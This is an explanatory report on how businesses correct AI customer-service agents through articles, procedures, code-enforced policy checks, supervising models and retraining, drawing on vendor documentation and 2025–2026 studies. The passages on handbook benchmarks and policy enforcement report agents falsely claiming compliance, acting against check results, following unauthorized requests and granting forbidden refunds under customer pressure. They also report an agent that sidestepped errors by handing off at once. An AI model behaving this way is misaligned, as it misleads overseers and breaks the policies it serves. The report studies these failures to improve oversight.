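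Fin lets a business name a preferred article for a type of question. The agent gives that article priority but still combines it with other content it selects as relevant. According to Fin's help page, an instruction not to use an article may fail if that article is the best match. To rule the article out, the business has to make it unavailable to the agent.

Articles can contradict each other just as instructions can. Gorgias' *Continuously improve AI Agent with Opportunities (Beta)* describes a tool that looks for conflicts between standing instructions, help articles, documents and web pages. It shows the two texts side by side with a summary of the conflict, and the reviewer can edit, disable or delete either one. It also lists topics that the agent repeatedly hands off or can't fully resolve, with the number of conversations each one affects.

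The tool can find conflicting texts, but someone at the business has to know which one is right. Gorgias bases these suggestions on past conversations and doesn't update them when the knowledge changes, so a reviewer may see a conflict that a colleague has already fixed. Dismissing a suggestion is permanent, so clearing the list in a hurry is risky.

When two texts conflict, removing the outdated one usually works better than adding a note about which is current, as with outdated memories. In Devanathan and colleagues' simulated support desks, agents that worked from rewritten notes also cost about half as much to run as agents that searched the original documents.

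### Articles drafted from the answers of human support staff

Often the missing answer exists only in old conversations between customers and human support staff. Sierra's *Insights 2.0* describes a tool called Expert Answers that turns these conversations into articles. After an analysis tool finds a topic that causes trouble, such as a change to billing, Expert Answers examines how staff resolved similar cases and drafts an article. A team edits and approves the draft, and the AI agent can use it once it is live.

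A resolved case doesn't prove that the answer was right, although Sierra calls the source material "proven human expertise". The customer may simply have believed a wrong answer. Suppose several staff members told customers that the guarantee covers a cracked screen for two years, when it covers only one year. The draft would probably repeat the mistake. If the team approved it, the agent would promise two years to everyone who asked, including customers who would otherwise have reached better-informed staff. The mistake would also be harder to find, because a reviewer or AI judge who compared the agent's answers with the knowledge base would find that they matched.

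Correct decisions can mislead as well. If a manager waived a cancellation fee after a death in the family, the draft might present the waiver as normal policy.

Sierra describes no safeguard against these errors apart from the team's approval. The approver should compare the draft with the contract or the written policy, since the conversations it was drafted from contain the same mistake. If a wrong article has already gone live, the business needs to correct it and find the customers who received the wrong answer. It also needs to tell the staff who first gave that answer, or the same error could return in the next draft.

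### Step-by-step procedures

Fin has had procedures since October 2025. An author can write the steps in plain language or describe the process and have Fin draft them. Since April 2026, authors have also been able to add if/else conditions and short pieces of Python code. A procedure for the broken parcel might look like this:

1. Ask for the order number and look up the order.
2. If the parcel arrived more than 30 days ago, hand off the conversation.
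3. If the item cost more than €100, ask for a photo of the damage.
4. Issue the refund and tell the customer the exact amount.

The comparisons in steps 2 and 3 are good candidates for fixed conditions, because a program will apply them the same way every time. The model still has to ask politely for the order number, understand a customer who sends the wrong one, and decide whether the photo shows damage.

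Intercom recommends procedures for wording that has to appear exactly, such as a legal disclaimer. The author should give the text and tell Fin to use it word for word. If the step introduces the text as an example, Fin treats it as flexible, and a general instruction to start with empathy may move the disclaimer out of the opening. If no branch covers a customer's situation, Fin may pick the closest branch instead of the stricter default.

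Some evidence suggests that procedures work better when a program keeps track of them. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs in 703 simulated support conversations. One agent had a fixed prompt, while the other had a changing prompt and an explicit model of the policy's control flow. The second design followed policy significantly better, and GPT-4o-mini using it outperformed the larger GPT-4o using the fixed prompt. Both models are now old, and the advantage may be smaller with current ones.

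Newer models still have trouble with long written procedures. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work in areas such as insurance, medical billing and human resources, under company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. Programs checked about 13 requirements per task, including actions the agent had to avoid. The best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every requirement in 36.2% of trials. Most leading configurations stayed below 25%.

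Allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled the top scores, which means that many of the failed attempts had missed only one. Some of these failures would still be serious in customer service. Agents carried out a required check and then acted against its result, or followed a plausible request from someone the handbook didn't authorize to make it. They also reported that they had complied when they hadn't.

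Agents can skip a step in even a short procedure when a customer pressures them. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a business customer complained about a service outage. The policy required the agent to verify the customer's entitlement, open a ticket and offer a 30-day extension, then offer a 50% service credit once if the customer declined. The agents retrieved the current policy in all but one trial. But when the customer declined the extension and demanded a refund, two of the three agent designs each recorded the required credit step in 20 of 30 trials, and the third in only 14. The researchers' own system, one of the two with 20, gave the agent the policy but left the order of the steps to the model.

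## Corrections enforced by code outside the model

Memories, instructions and articles are all text that the model may misread or ignore. If a rule must never fail, a business can enforce it with ordinary software. The software can check an action before it runs and, for example, refuse to issue a refund. It can also check the model's output and, for example, hold back a drafted reply.

### A refund rule in code

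Sierra gives the example of a shop that accepts returns only within 30 days of purchase. To enforce this, an engineer can put the rule inside the refund tool. When the model requests a refund for an order, the tool takes these steps:

1. Look up the order in the shop's database and read the purchase date.
2. If the order or the date is missing, refuse.
3. Count the days since the purchase. If there are more than 30, refuse.
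4. Otherwise, issue the refund and log it.

Suppose a customer bought headphones 45 days ago and politely asks for an exception. The model may well agree, as agents usually did in Devanathan and colleagues' simulated support desks, but the tool calculates that 45 days have passed and blocks the exception regardless of the model's output. This check will still work after the vendor switches to a new model.

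Step 2 is easy to forget. A tool that refuses only orders older than 30 days might refund an order with no recorded date, because it has nothing to compare. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system that refuses an action when data is missing or malformed. The system also records each approved action before carrying it out, so an agent that gets no answer and tries again can't issue the same refund twice.

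The tool's refusal message should also include the reason. When the message in Sankar and colleagues' system stated only that an action had not been carried out, agents often repeated the request. When it included the broken rule and a hint, blocked requests fell from 983 to 719, and the number of times agents met the missing requirement and then completed the action rose from 34 to 48.

### What the refund rule leaves open

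The tool controls whether a refund is issued, but the agent can still tell the customer that the money is on its way before it calls the tool, or even after the tool has rejected the request. The business then has to break a written promise or issue the refund manually.

The rule also works only if the tool applies it to the right facts. If the tool accepts a purchase date from the model, the model might supply the delivery date instead, and the tool would approve a refund it should refuse. *VeriGuard* (2025) checks agents' actions with formally verified code, but in its experiments a language model fills in the values that the code checks, so it has the same weakness. Looking up the date in the database avoids this problem, although the model can still pick the wrong order. If the customer also bought a charger ten days ago and the agent enters that order number, the tool will apply the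 rule correctly but refund the wrong item.

A business also has to review the agent's other tools. An agent that can issue store credit may offer the customer the price of the headphones as credit, unless the credit tool has the same limit. A check on actions also can't help when the agent should have acted and didn't. If the agent wrongly turns away a customer who bought the headphones last week, it never calls the refund tool, so the check never runs.

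Checks on drafted replies can catch some of these errors. A program can compare every web address in a draft with a list of the business's real pages, which would stop an invented link. It can also hold back any draft containing the word "refund" unless the log shows a successful refund. That check would miss "you'll have your money back by Friday" and wrongly hold back "I'm afraid I can't offer a refund". It may be better to let the program send the confirmation itself, with the exact amount, once the refund has gone through.

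### Converting a written policy into checks

The systems behind an agent's tools don't always enforce the company's rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks. The airline's booking system doesn't check cancellations against the airline's rules, and the written policy warns the agent about this twice.

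An engineer can write the missing checks by hand, but a long policy needs many of them. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from IBM that automates most of the work. A language model links each passage of the policy to the tools it concerns and writes examples of requests that follow or break that passage. The system turns these examples into tests. A model then writes a check for each tool and revises it until the check passes the tests or the model runs out of attempts. The finished checks run just before the agent uses a tool.

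The best checks passed 82% of 61 hand-written tests when people had matched the policy to the tools, and 75% when a model had. The models were from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones would probably do better, but any error left in a check will recur whenever the same case comes up.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a similar service, described in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A business can write a rule in plain language, and the service translates it into Cedar, a language for permissions. A gateway between the agent and its tools then allows or refuses each request. Even a simple rule can change in translation. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the example code allows only amounts below $500. The code also checks one request at a time, so an agent could issue two refunds of $400 each.

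Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often such translations go wrong. They had a language model extract rules from τ²-bench's policies five times and kept the rules that most runs produced. Ordinary code checked every candidate rule, and 37% of those for the airline and 13% of those for the shop could not work as written. For example, the shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two lookup tools the agent needed to identify the customer.

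Other mistakes appeared only when the researchers applied the rules to recorded conversations. Under a phone company's policy, the agent was supposed to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule instead blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue. It would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations the agent had handled successfully.

### Results on simulated customer service

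Zwerdling and colleagues tested their checks on 22 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Without checks, the agent handled five of the 22 tasks correctly in all ten attempts. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised the number to six, while the automatic checks raised it to 11. This is fairly direct evidence that code can enforce a rule better than another reminder. However, a check that refused too often would lose little on these tasks, because refusing is usually correct.

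Later studies also include tasks where the agent has to act. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which messages and tool results came before each action, so its rules can refer to them. One rule blocks a booking with luggage unless the customer asked for luggage. Across three models, the share of tasks completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 58.0% to 67.3% on airline tasks and from 71.9% to 74.6% on shop tasks. Most of the airline gain came from GPT-5.2, which rose from 34% to 62%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 76% to 68%. The checks typically took less than a millisecond.

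Yu and colleagues counted broken rules as well as completed tasks. They used a separate, hand-written set of rules to check every change the agent made to bookings, orders or accounts:

| | Airline, no checks | Airline, with checks | Shop, no checks | Shop, with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
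| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The differences in completed tasks are small enough to be due to chance, although the airline agent became significantly more consistent across repeated attempts. The fall in broken rules is much clearer. Its size depends partly on whether one "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes. If it can, the violation rates without checks are 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop. About half of the 40 violations that remained at the shop concerned two clauses for which the system had produced no rule.

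Without checks, 52 of the 239 shop conversations that the benchmark counted as successful contained at least one violation, so task scores alone would not have revealed many of the violations.

Sankar and colleagues went further and proved mathematically that their program applies its formal rules correctly. Five fairly small models carried out at least 33 forbidden actions on τ²-bench without the program and none with it. Task success was 72.7% without the program and 70.9% with it, which is not a significant difference. The proof doesn't show that the formal rules match the company's policy. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them, so the rules still lack anything that both missed.

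The checks also did much less against attacks that used the text of a reply. In simulated customer service and travel tasks, these attacks succeeded in 41.0% of cases without the checks and 30.2% with them.

### How Agent Gym corrects finished output

Google Cloud's Agent Gym applies its rules after the agent has finished a case. Omran and colleagues designed it to be added to an existing agent without changing its code. Agent Gym keeps the agent's original output and saves a corrected version beside it, so a business can compare the two or undo a correction.

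In their open-source invoice example, the agent extracts data from the documents, runs several checks and accepts or rejects each invoice, saving every stage as structured data with named fields. An investigation agent then compares the result with a plain-language rules book in three layers:

1. Ordinary code checks whether each value came from the right source and whether the agent skipped a required step.
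2. A language model reads the rules book and sorts its rules into groups. It does this again only when the rules book changes.
3. A language model checks the case against each group of rules. If it finds a possible violation, it repeats the check twice and reports the violation only if all three runs agree.

The triple check reduces false alarms but misses more violations. Suppose one run catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant cases. If the runs were independent, all three would wrongly flag only about 0.01% of compliant cases (0.05³), but they would catch only 73% of violations (0.9³). In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so both figures would be closer to those for a single run. The system also treats ambiguous cases as compliant. If a case scores below 60% for compliance, processing stops before the correction stage.

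The correction engine applies rules that experts have approved. Each rule has one or more conditions, built from a set of 21 operators. The operators can test, for example, whether a field equals a value, contains a phrase, matches a text pattern, exceeds a number, appears in a list or is empty. A condition can also compare one field with another. A rule applies only if all its conditions hold, and no language model takes part in that decision.

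The engine can then make three kinds of correction:

| Correction | When it is used | What produces the new output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field edit | The right value is always the same | Code |
| Surgical patch | Certain fields need a value that depends on the case | A language model |
| Pipeline continuation | The agent stopped too early, for example by rejecting an invoice at the first stage | A language model, which completes the remaining stages |

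Only field edits are carried out entirely by code. For continuations and patches, code reliably detects when a case meets the rule's conditions, but the model writes the correction and can get it wrong. If several rules apply, the engine combines them and runs continuations first, then patches, then field edits. This limits it to two model calls per case.

### From an expert's complaint to a rule

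An expert can create a rule by describing the problem in ordinary language. Suppose the agent rejected an invoice because it had no tax number, and the expert writes that this supplier doesn't need one. Agent Gym handles the complaint as follows:

1. A language model reads the complaint, the case, the existing rules and the rules book, and drafts a rule. Its conditions might be that the supplier has a certain name and that the reason for rejection mentions a tax number.
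2. Code checks that the draft has the right format.
3. Code tests the draft on the invoice the expert complained about. If the conditions don't match, the model broadens them.
4. Code tests the draft on a sample of other cases. If it finds unintended matches, the model narrows the conditions, for example by adding a range of amounts.
5. The cycle repeats up to three times. If unintended matches remain, the expert sees a warning.

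The rule takes effect only after the expert approves it. Before saving it, the system checks for conflicts with existing rules and makes a backup.

This loop tests which cases a rule matches, but not whether the correction is right, so Omran and colleagues' claim that it "guarantees rule correctness" is too strong. The sample can also miss rare problems. If a rule matches none of 100 randomly chosen cases, it could still match up to about 3% of all cases. The system also reports every other matching case as collateral, so if the agent made the same mistake with a second supplier, the model may narrow the rule until it no longer covers that supplier.

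The paper gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how many errors Agent Gym corrects or how many it introduces. The evidence is a working example in a single field, with tests of its components. People still have to write the rules book and the configuration file by hand. The system doesn't yet track whether each rule improves results, or retire rules that are no longer useful.

### From invoices to conversations

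Agent Gym needs structured output, and a support agent already produces some. A refund request, for example, has an order number, an amount and perhaps a reason, which the same kinds of conditions could check. An invoice decision can wait for a correction, but refunded money is hard to get back, so the check would have to run before the agent sends it.

The method probably carries over best to the records an agent writes after a conversation, such as a ticket's category, its priority or the team responsible. If the agent always files broken chargers under "delivery", a field edit can fix that without delaying the customer.

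Replies are much harder to check, because they have no named fields. A business could have another model read each draft and fill in a field such as "promises a refund: yes or no", which a fixed rule could check. The rule would be reliable, but the field would depend on a model's judgement. The triple check would also keep customers waiting. Pipeline continuation would rarely work, since the next step in a conversation usually depends on what the customer says.

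### A second model as supervisor

Many rules concern the conversation itself. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) found that 29 of the 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy depend on the dialogue or on earlier tool results. For example, the customer must explicitly confirm a booking. Code can check this if the customer confirms by pressing a button, because the program can log the click. If the customer writes "fine, go ahead then", something has to interpret the message.

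Vendors use a second language model for this kind of judgement. The supervisors described in Sierra's *Confidence in every conversation* check each reply for factual accuracy and policy compliance while the agent is generating it, and can correct the agent or hand off the conversation. Unlike the refund tool, a supervisor could detect that the agent has promised money it can't pay. It can also miss the promise or flag a good reply, and Sierra gives no error rates.

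The closest measurements come from Kang and colleagues, although their second model checks actions and not replies. It reads the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist, then either allows the action or tells the agent what is missing. They compared it with IBM's code checks on all 50 airline tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed correctly in all four attempts:

| Agent | No checks | Code checks | Second model |
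| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The code checks made two of the three agents worse because they blocked legitimate requests. Of the 26 tasks where the agent had to make a change, Sonnet consistently completed 13 without the checks and 5 with them. The comparison may slightly underrate code checks. Kang and colleagues report that the checks they tested could not read the conversation, whereas Zwerdling and colleagues list the conversation among the inputs to their checks.

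The second model also made mistakes. With GPT 5.4, the agent correctly handled all 24 tasks that called for a refusal, in every attempt. When the simulated customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, the number of tasks it handled correctly every time fell to 21. A date check in a refund tool would not be affected by such a claim.

Models can get even simple dates wrong. Yu and colleagues compared their fixed rules with Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an older model, on 160 actions. The results differed on 77. In 30 of these cases, the model was wrong about facts in the record. Four of those errors placed a booking made 23 hours earlier outside a 24-hour cancellation window. In three other cases, the fixed rules had missed a violation. Nearly all the rest were differences in interpretation.

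A business can therefore leave dates, amounts and payment methods to code, and use a supervising model for promises, tone and consent. In the headphones case, the refund tool would count the 45 days, and the supervisor would compare the agent's reply with the tool's refusal. If the supervisor missed a false promise of a refund, the customer would still see the promise, but the tool would not pay the refund.

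## Feedback used to retrain models

Gorgias uses ratings of AI conversations to monitor quality and plan product improvements. Unlike a correction to the returns article, a bad rating doesn't immediately change what the next customer with a broken parcel reads.

Ratings also hold less information than corrections. In Tablan and colleagues' banking experiment, corrections raised Mistral Large's success rate to 2.6 times its level without memory, compared with 1.6 times when the agent learned only whether it had passed or failed each task.

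Vendors, and businesses that run their own models, can also use feedback to retrain the language model itself, which changes its weights.

### What vendors say about training on a business's data

Intercom trains its own models on Fin's conversations with customers unless the business opts out. It does not train on customers' conversations with human support staff. According to Doyle's *AI model training and fine-tuning*, the training data typically includes the conversation, details such as its date and the length of the answers, and the articles Fin retrieved. Intercom first removes anything that identifies the customer or the business. Doyle does not list reviewers' ratings or comments, so a business may contribute to training just by letting customers use Fin.

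Intercom automatically excludes some businesses, including those on trial accounts, those with European or Australian hosting, and those with a contract covering US health data. Others can opt out in their settings, and Intercom processes the request within 30 days. After that, it creates no new training data from the business's conversations, but Doyle doesn't promise to retrain models that have already learned from them.

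Sierra's statements are harder to reconcile. Sierra promises in *Optimize your agent* that "Your data is never used to train models". Elsewhere, it says that it trains its own models on aggregated, de-identified example conversations, and in a third place that it uses data only as the business instructs and never shares it with other businesses. Sierra dates none of these statements, so one may be obsolete. They could also all be true if Sierra doesn't count de-identified conversations as the business's data. A business that cares about the difference should have it settled in its contract.

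Zendesk, another vendor of customer-service software, says it sanitises a business's data before training any model that other businesses could use. It says these models produce labels rather than text, which lowers the risk that one business's data appears in another's replies. Model developers also have their own terms. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on data from organisations that use its models through its API unless they opt in.

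Intercom has gone furthest in replacing general models with its own. It said in *Announcing Fin Apex* that nearly all of Fin's English chat and email conversations now ran on Apex. According to Intercom figures reported by the technology news site VentureBeat, Apex had a resolution rate of 73.1%, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and 69.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 2.8 percent lead that Intercom claims is therefore two percentage points over GPT-5.4. Fin now advertises Apex 2.0, with 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer invented statements than the first version. Apex 2.0 also has a stronger base model, so these figures don't show how much the new training data contributed.

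A model that thousands of businesses share can't learn one shop's rule that customers needn't return broken goods, because another shop may require returns. Retraining can still improve behavior that every business wants, such as asking for a missing detail before acting.

### Airbnb's annotations from live support

The most detailed study of feedback from support staff comes from Airbnb. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a system that searches Airbnb's policies and past cases and drafts two replies to each customer message. A member of the human support staff then answers the customer, with or without one of the drafts, and records four things:

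1. **Preference.** Which draft is better, and is it slightly better, better or significantly better?
2. **Adoption.** Did the staff member use the draft, and why or why not?
3. **Relevance.** Was each source behind the draft relevant to the case?
4. **Missing knowledge.** Which policy or unwritten practice did the staff member need that the system hadn't found?

Forty staff members who served US customers by message annotated more than 5,000 cases, each doing about 11 a day alongside their normal work. The median time per step was between one and two minutes, so annotating probably took each person around an hour a day. Airbnb reports that they were still about as productive as colleagues who didn't annotate.

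At Airbnb, annotators previously worked through old conversations in spreadsheets, and each model update took three months. With annotations from live work and an automated training pipeline, Airbnb could update its models in weeks. It retrained the models that find and rank sources as well as the one that writes replies.

People and an AI judge also checked whether the annotations matched what staff had done. An annotation was inconsistent if, for example, a staff member called a policy irrelevant and then relied on it in the reply. Annotations of source relevance were consistent 92.3% of the time in live work, compared with 43.6% in the old process. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since someone who has just answered a customer knows which policies they used.

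Timing mattered most for annotations of missing knowledge. In a separate comparison on about 2,000 cases, 76.5% of these annotations passed the check when staff made them during the conversation, compared with 63.9% when they did so afterwards. Waiting made almost no difference for the other three steps. Staff should therefore record a missing article as soon as they notice it, but can leave the ratings for later.

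The researchers compared their new models with the existing ones and with models retrained on the old kind of annotations:

| Measure | Existing models | Retrained on old annotations | Retrained on live annotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant sources found among the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 sources that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
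| Citation correctness | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Response correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Airbnb's headline figures, such as an 8.4% gain in helpfulness, compare the new models with the existing ones. They therefore include the gain from retraining on old annotations, which made up 41% to 70% of the total, depending on the measure. Live annotations improved helpfulness by 3.2% over old ones.

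Even that comparison favours the live annotations. The researchers trained on the first 90% of them and tested on the last 10%, so the test cases shared their staff, annotation tool and period with the live training data but not with the other training set. Splitting by time is still good practice, because a deployed model also has to handle cases that come after its training.

In direct comparisons, people preferred the new system's reply 60.1% of the time and the existing system's 33.3% of the time, and staff adopted 4.5% more of its drafts. The results show that the drafts improved. Human support staff still sent every reply during the study, so it did not measure how often the system would have misled customers if it had answered alone.

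### How preference training works

Airbnb trained its reply model on the preferences with a method called odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). Each training example consists of a customer's message with the retrieved sources, the reply that staff preferred (y⁺) and the reply they liked less (y⁻). Suppose that both replies tell the customer with the broken parcel about a refund, but y⁺ begins with an apology. Training then works as follows:

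1. The model calculates how likely it would be to write each token of each reply. An average over the tokens gives P(y⁺) and P(y⁻), so a long reply isn't at a disadvantage.
2. The training program turns both probabilities into odds, P / (1 − P), and divides the first by the second to get the odds ratio r.
3. It calculates a penalty, or loss, which is high if the model favours the reply that staff liked less:

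   preference loss = −ln( r / (1 + r) )

4. It adds a second loss for failing to imitate y⁺ token by token. This helps to keep the model writing normal replies while it learns the comparison.
5. It changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and moves on to the next examples.

If the model starts with P(y⁺) = 0.5 and P(y⁻) = 0.6, the odds are 1 and 1.5, so their ratio r is 0.67 and the preference loss is 0.92. If training reverses the two probabilities, r rises to 1.5 and the loss falls to 0.51. Airbnb trained on its examples three times, using equal numbers of new and older ones.

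The program never learns why staff preferred a reply. If they tend to prefer warm, confident replies, the model becomes warmer and more confident, even where the preferred reply happened to cite the wrong policy. One of Airbnb's smaller experiments suggests that something like this happened:

| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (existing model) | 0.694 | 0.123 |
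| Clearly preferred replies | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Clearly preferred replies that staff also adopted | 0.718 | 0.137 |

The existing model's scores differ from those in the main comparison, so the two tables can't be combined. Citation correctness is the number of sources on both the model's list and the staff's list, divided by the number on either list. If the model cites a and b while staff chose a, c and d, the score is 1/4.

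Training on preferences alone raised helpfulness by 10% but lowered citation correctness by 11%. When the researchers kept only the preferred replies that staff had also adopted, two-thirds of the helpfulness gain disappeared, but citation correctness rose above its starting point. A likely reason is that staff can prefer the better of two bad drafts without being willing to send it. When they adopt a draft, they use it to answer a real customer, so they have a reason to check it against the policy.

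The helpfulness score probably overstates how much the model lost through this filter. The score came partly from a judge that Airbnb had trained on experts' preferences, so a model trained only on preferences was learning to give much the same kind of answers that the judge scored highly. The version with the highest helpfulness score also had the worst citations, so a business that measured only helpfulness would have chosen it.

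### Thumbs down at NVIDIA

Simple ratings can yield little feedback. NVIDIA has an internal assistant that answers employees' questions about subjects such as benefits, policies and the cafeteria menu. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, collected 1,224 ratings of its answers over three months, 495 of them negative. The assistant is available to 30,000 people and receives about 2,000 different questions a week, so employees probably rated only about one question in twenty.

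The researchers then had to find the cause of each bad answer. In 26 of the 495 cases, the assistant had sent the question to the wrong specialist component. For example, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the component for public holidays. In roughly another 3% of cases, the assistant had reworded the question badly. NVIDIA retrained the models for these two steps, but this left more than nine in ten of the negative ratings unaddressed.

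A retrained model with 8 billion parameters chose the component with 96% accuracy, the same as the old model with 70 billion, and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. The time saved is useful, but accuracy did not improve. For rewording, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%. The researchers measured this on artificial questions that another model had generated from only four real errors, so the gain on employees' questions is uncertain.

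### Accepted and rejected actions at T-Tech

More recent deployments rely less on ratings and more on what staff do. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the company T-Tech that operates the software used by support staff. The system first learned from recordings of staff at work. Then it suggested the next step, such as clicking a button or sending a message, and staff either accepted the suggestion or carried out the right step themselves.

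Retraining on these corrections helped with difficult cases. A model trained on 170,000 recorded steps chose the right action in 14.9% of the cases where staff had rejected an earlier suggestion. Adding 40,000 corrected steps to the training data raised this to 25.7%, while accuracy on ordinary steps stayed at about 71%. Preference training on the same feedback produced no gain.

One probable reason is that staff often rejected suggestions that weren't wrong. From samples of 9,370 rejected suggestions, the researchers estimated that 37.2% of rejections came from personal preference or concerned optional steps. For instance, a staff member might reject a good greeting because they would have worded it differently. It would help if review tools let people mark errors separately from preferences, because a model trained on the two together learns the preferences along with the corrections.

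The same feedback still helped T-Tech decide when the system could act alone. T-Tech trained a second model to predict whether staff would accept a suggestion, and the system carried out important steps only when the prediction was above a threshold. In a controlled test with about 15,000 customers per group, the average time staff spent on each customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds, with no significant change in outcome quality. The system completed 45% of sessions without staff. Staff accepted most suggested clicks but only about half of the suggested messages.

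### Five rounds of retraining at Keeta

The clearest case of retraining an agent that talks directly to customers is Keeta, the international food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, set out to replace GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of their own, based on an open model with 31 billion parameters. They first trained it on conversations that the existing agent had handled well, then retrained it five times on its own mistakes. Each round worked like this:

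1. A separate, stronger model looks for errors in the agent's conversations around the clock, and an independent review has to confirm each one.
2. The system looks for the cause. If a written policy or a tool was at fault, people fix that, and the conversation doesn't go into training.
3. If the agent's model was at fault, the system cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision. Another model writes a small correction, using only facts the agent could have known at that point.
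4. A frozen copy of the agent's model, the teacher, reads the conversation together with the diagnosis and the correction. The model in training, the student, reads only the conversation and writes a new reply.
5. For each token of that reply, the program compares the two models' probabilities and moves the student's towards the teacher's.

This is called self-distillation. The student does not have to copy another model's wording, and training changes it little except where the diagnosis makes a difference.

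Over the five rounds, the share with a confirmed error among 559 simulated conversations fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Almost all the fall came in the first and last rounds. The share of cases the agent completed correctly rose less, from 93.0% to 94.1%, and stayed below GPT-5.4's 96.8%. Among real customers, satisfaction started 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's and ended 1.7 points above it, though the final difference could be due to chance. Full replacement cuts the cost per service order by 70.5%.

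The error rates call for some caution. Jiang and colleagues chose the final version from four variants by comparing their results on the same 559 cases, which probably makes its error rate look slightly lower than it is. They haven't yet checked the automatic review against human labels, and engineers repaired the surrounding software between versions.

The researchers also tried two simpler ways of using the corrections from the last round. One only trained the model to imitate the corrected replies. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trained it to prefer the corrected reply to the faulty one, with no separate imitation loss.

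| Version | Cases completed correctly | Conversations with a confirmed error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the last round | 95.2% | 4.11% |
| Imitation | Not tested; the model called tools endlessly | Not tested |
| Preference training (DPO) | 15.1% | 1.88% |
| Self-distillation | 94.1% | 1.97% |

After preference training, the agent handed customers to human support staff in its first turn. It had the lowest error rate in the table because an agent that hands off immediately has few chances to make a mistake. Jiang and colleagues attribute the behavior to the small amount of data. The final round used 280 corrections, while the initial imitation training, which was stable, used about fifty times as many examples. Airbnb had thousands of annotated cases and mixed them with older data. Preference training may therefore not work for a business whose reviewers write a few hundred corrections.

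Customer satisfaction ratings would have provided far more data, but the researchers decided against rewarding the model for high ratings. Most customers never rate a conversation, and those who do give one rating at the end, which doesn't show which decisions were good or bad. The rating may also reflect a late courier, the refund policy or the food.

### Retraining or stored text

Retraining can change an agent's behavior in every conversation without relying on retrieving the right memory or adding to a long list of instructions. If an agent keeps acting before it has the facts, even though its instructions tell it to ask first, adding another instruction may not help much.

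The main practical drawback of retraining is that it is slow. Even after Airbnb automated the process, an update took weeks, while an edited article can reach the agent within minutes. The new model must also be tested again on everything it used to do well, because training on new errors can damage old abilities. At Airbnb, models trained only on new annotations ranked sources less precisely than models trained on both old and new ones, on both recent and historical cases.

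A correction made by retraining is hard to inspect, because nobody can look up a single rule among billions of weights. Undoing it usually means going back to an earlier version of the model, which also removes everything else the model learned in that round of training.

A business that switches models can also keep using its stored text, but it has to repeat any retraining because retrained weights belong to one model. Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large the memories built up by Claude Sonnet 5, and vice versa. Compared with no memory, success rates rose by 22.4 percentage points for Mistral and 6.6 for Sonnet.

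Editing the text a model reads works best when a policy changes, and retraining works best when the model fails to follow the policy it was given. Keeta keeps its policies in that text and trains the model on errors made under several versions of them, pairing each error with the version that applied at the time. This is meant to make the model better at following whatever policy it receives, without memorising one that will soon change. Jiang and colleagues haven't yet measured how well a trained model follows a policy revised after its training. In the broken parcel case, the new returns rule would go in an article, where someone can change it again next month. Retraining would be for an agent that reads the article and still asks for the parcel back.

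## Approving, testing and reversing a change

Most corrections are short texts that a reviewer can write in a few minutes, but how soon they reach customers depends on the platform. Morgan (2026), writing for Ada in *Manage your AI agent with the tools your team already trusts*, describes platforms where a change made to the agent in a dashboard "goes straight to live traffic". Other platforms add an approval, a test or a gradual release before the change reaches everyone.

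### Corrections drafted by an AI

The ElevenLabs coach drafts memories for a reviewer to approve, and it can also propose rewrites of the agent's procedures and system prompt. The reviewer opens a finished conversation, clicks "Analyze with coach" and asks a question such as "What went wrong?" If the coach finds a clear improvement, it writes a proposal with a rationale and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text. The proposal stays pending until a person clicks Approve or Reject in the dashboard or in Slack. ElevenLabs applies approved changes immediately, and its instructions for using the coach don't include a step for testing them first.

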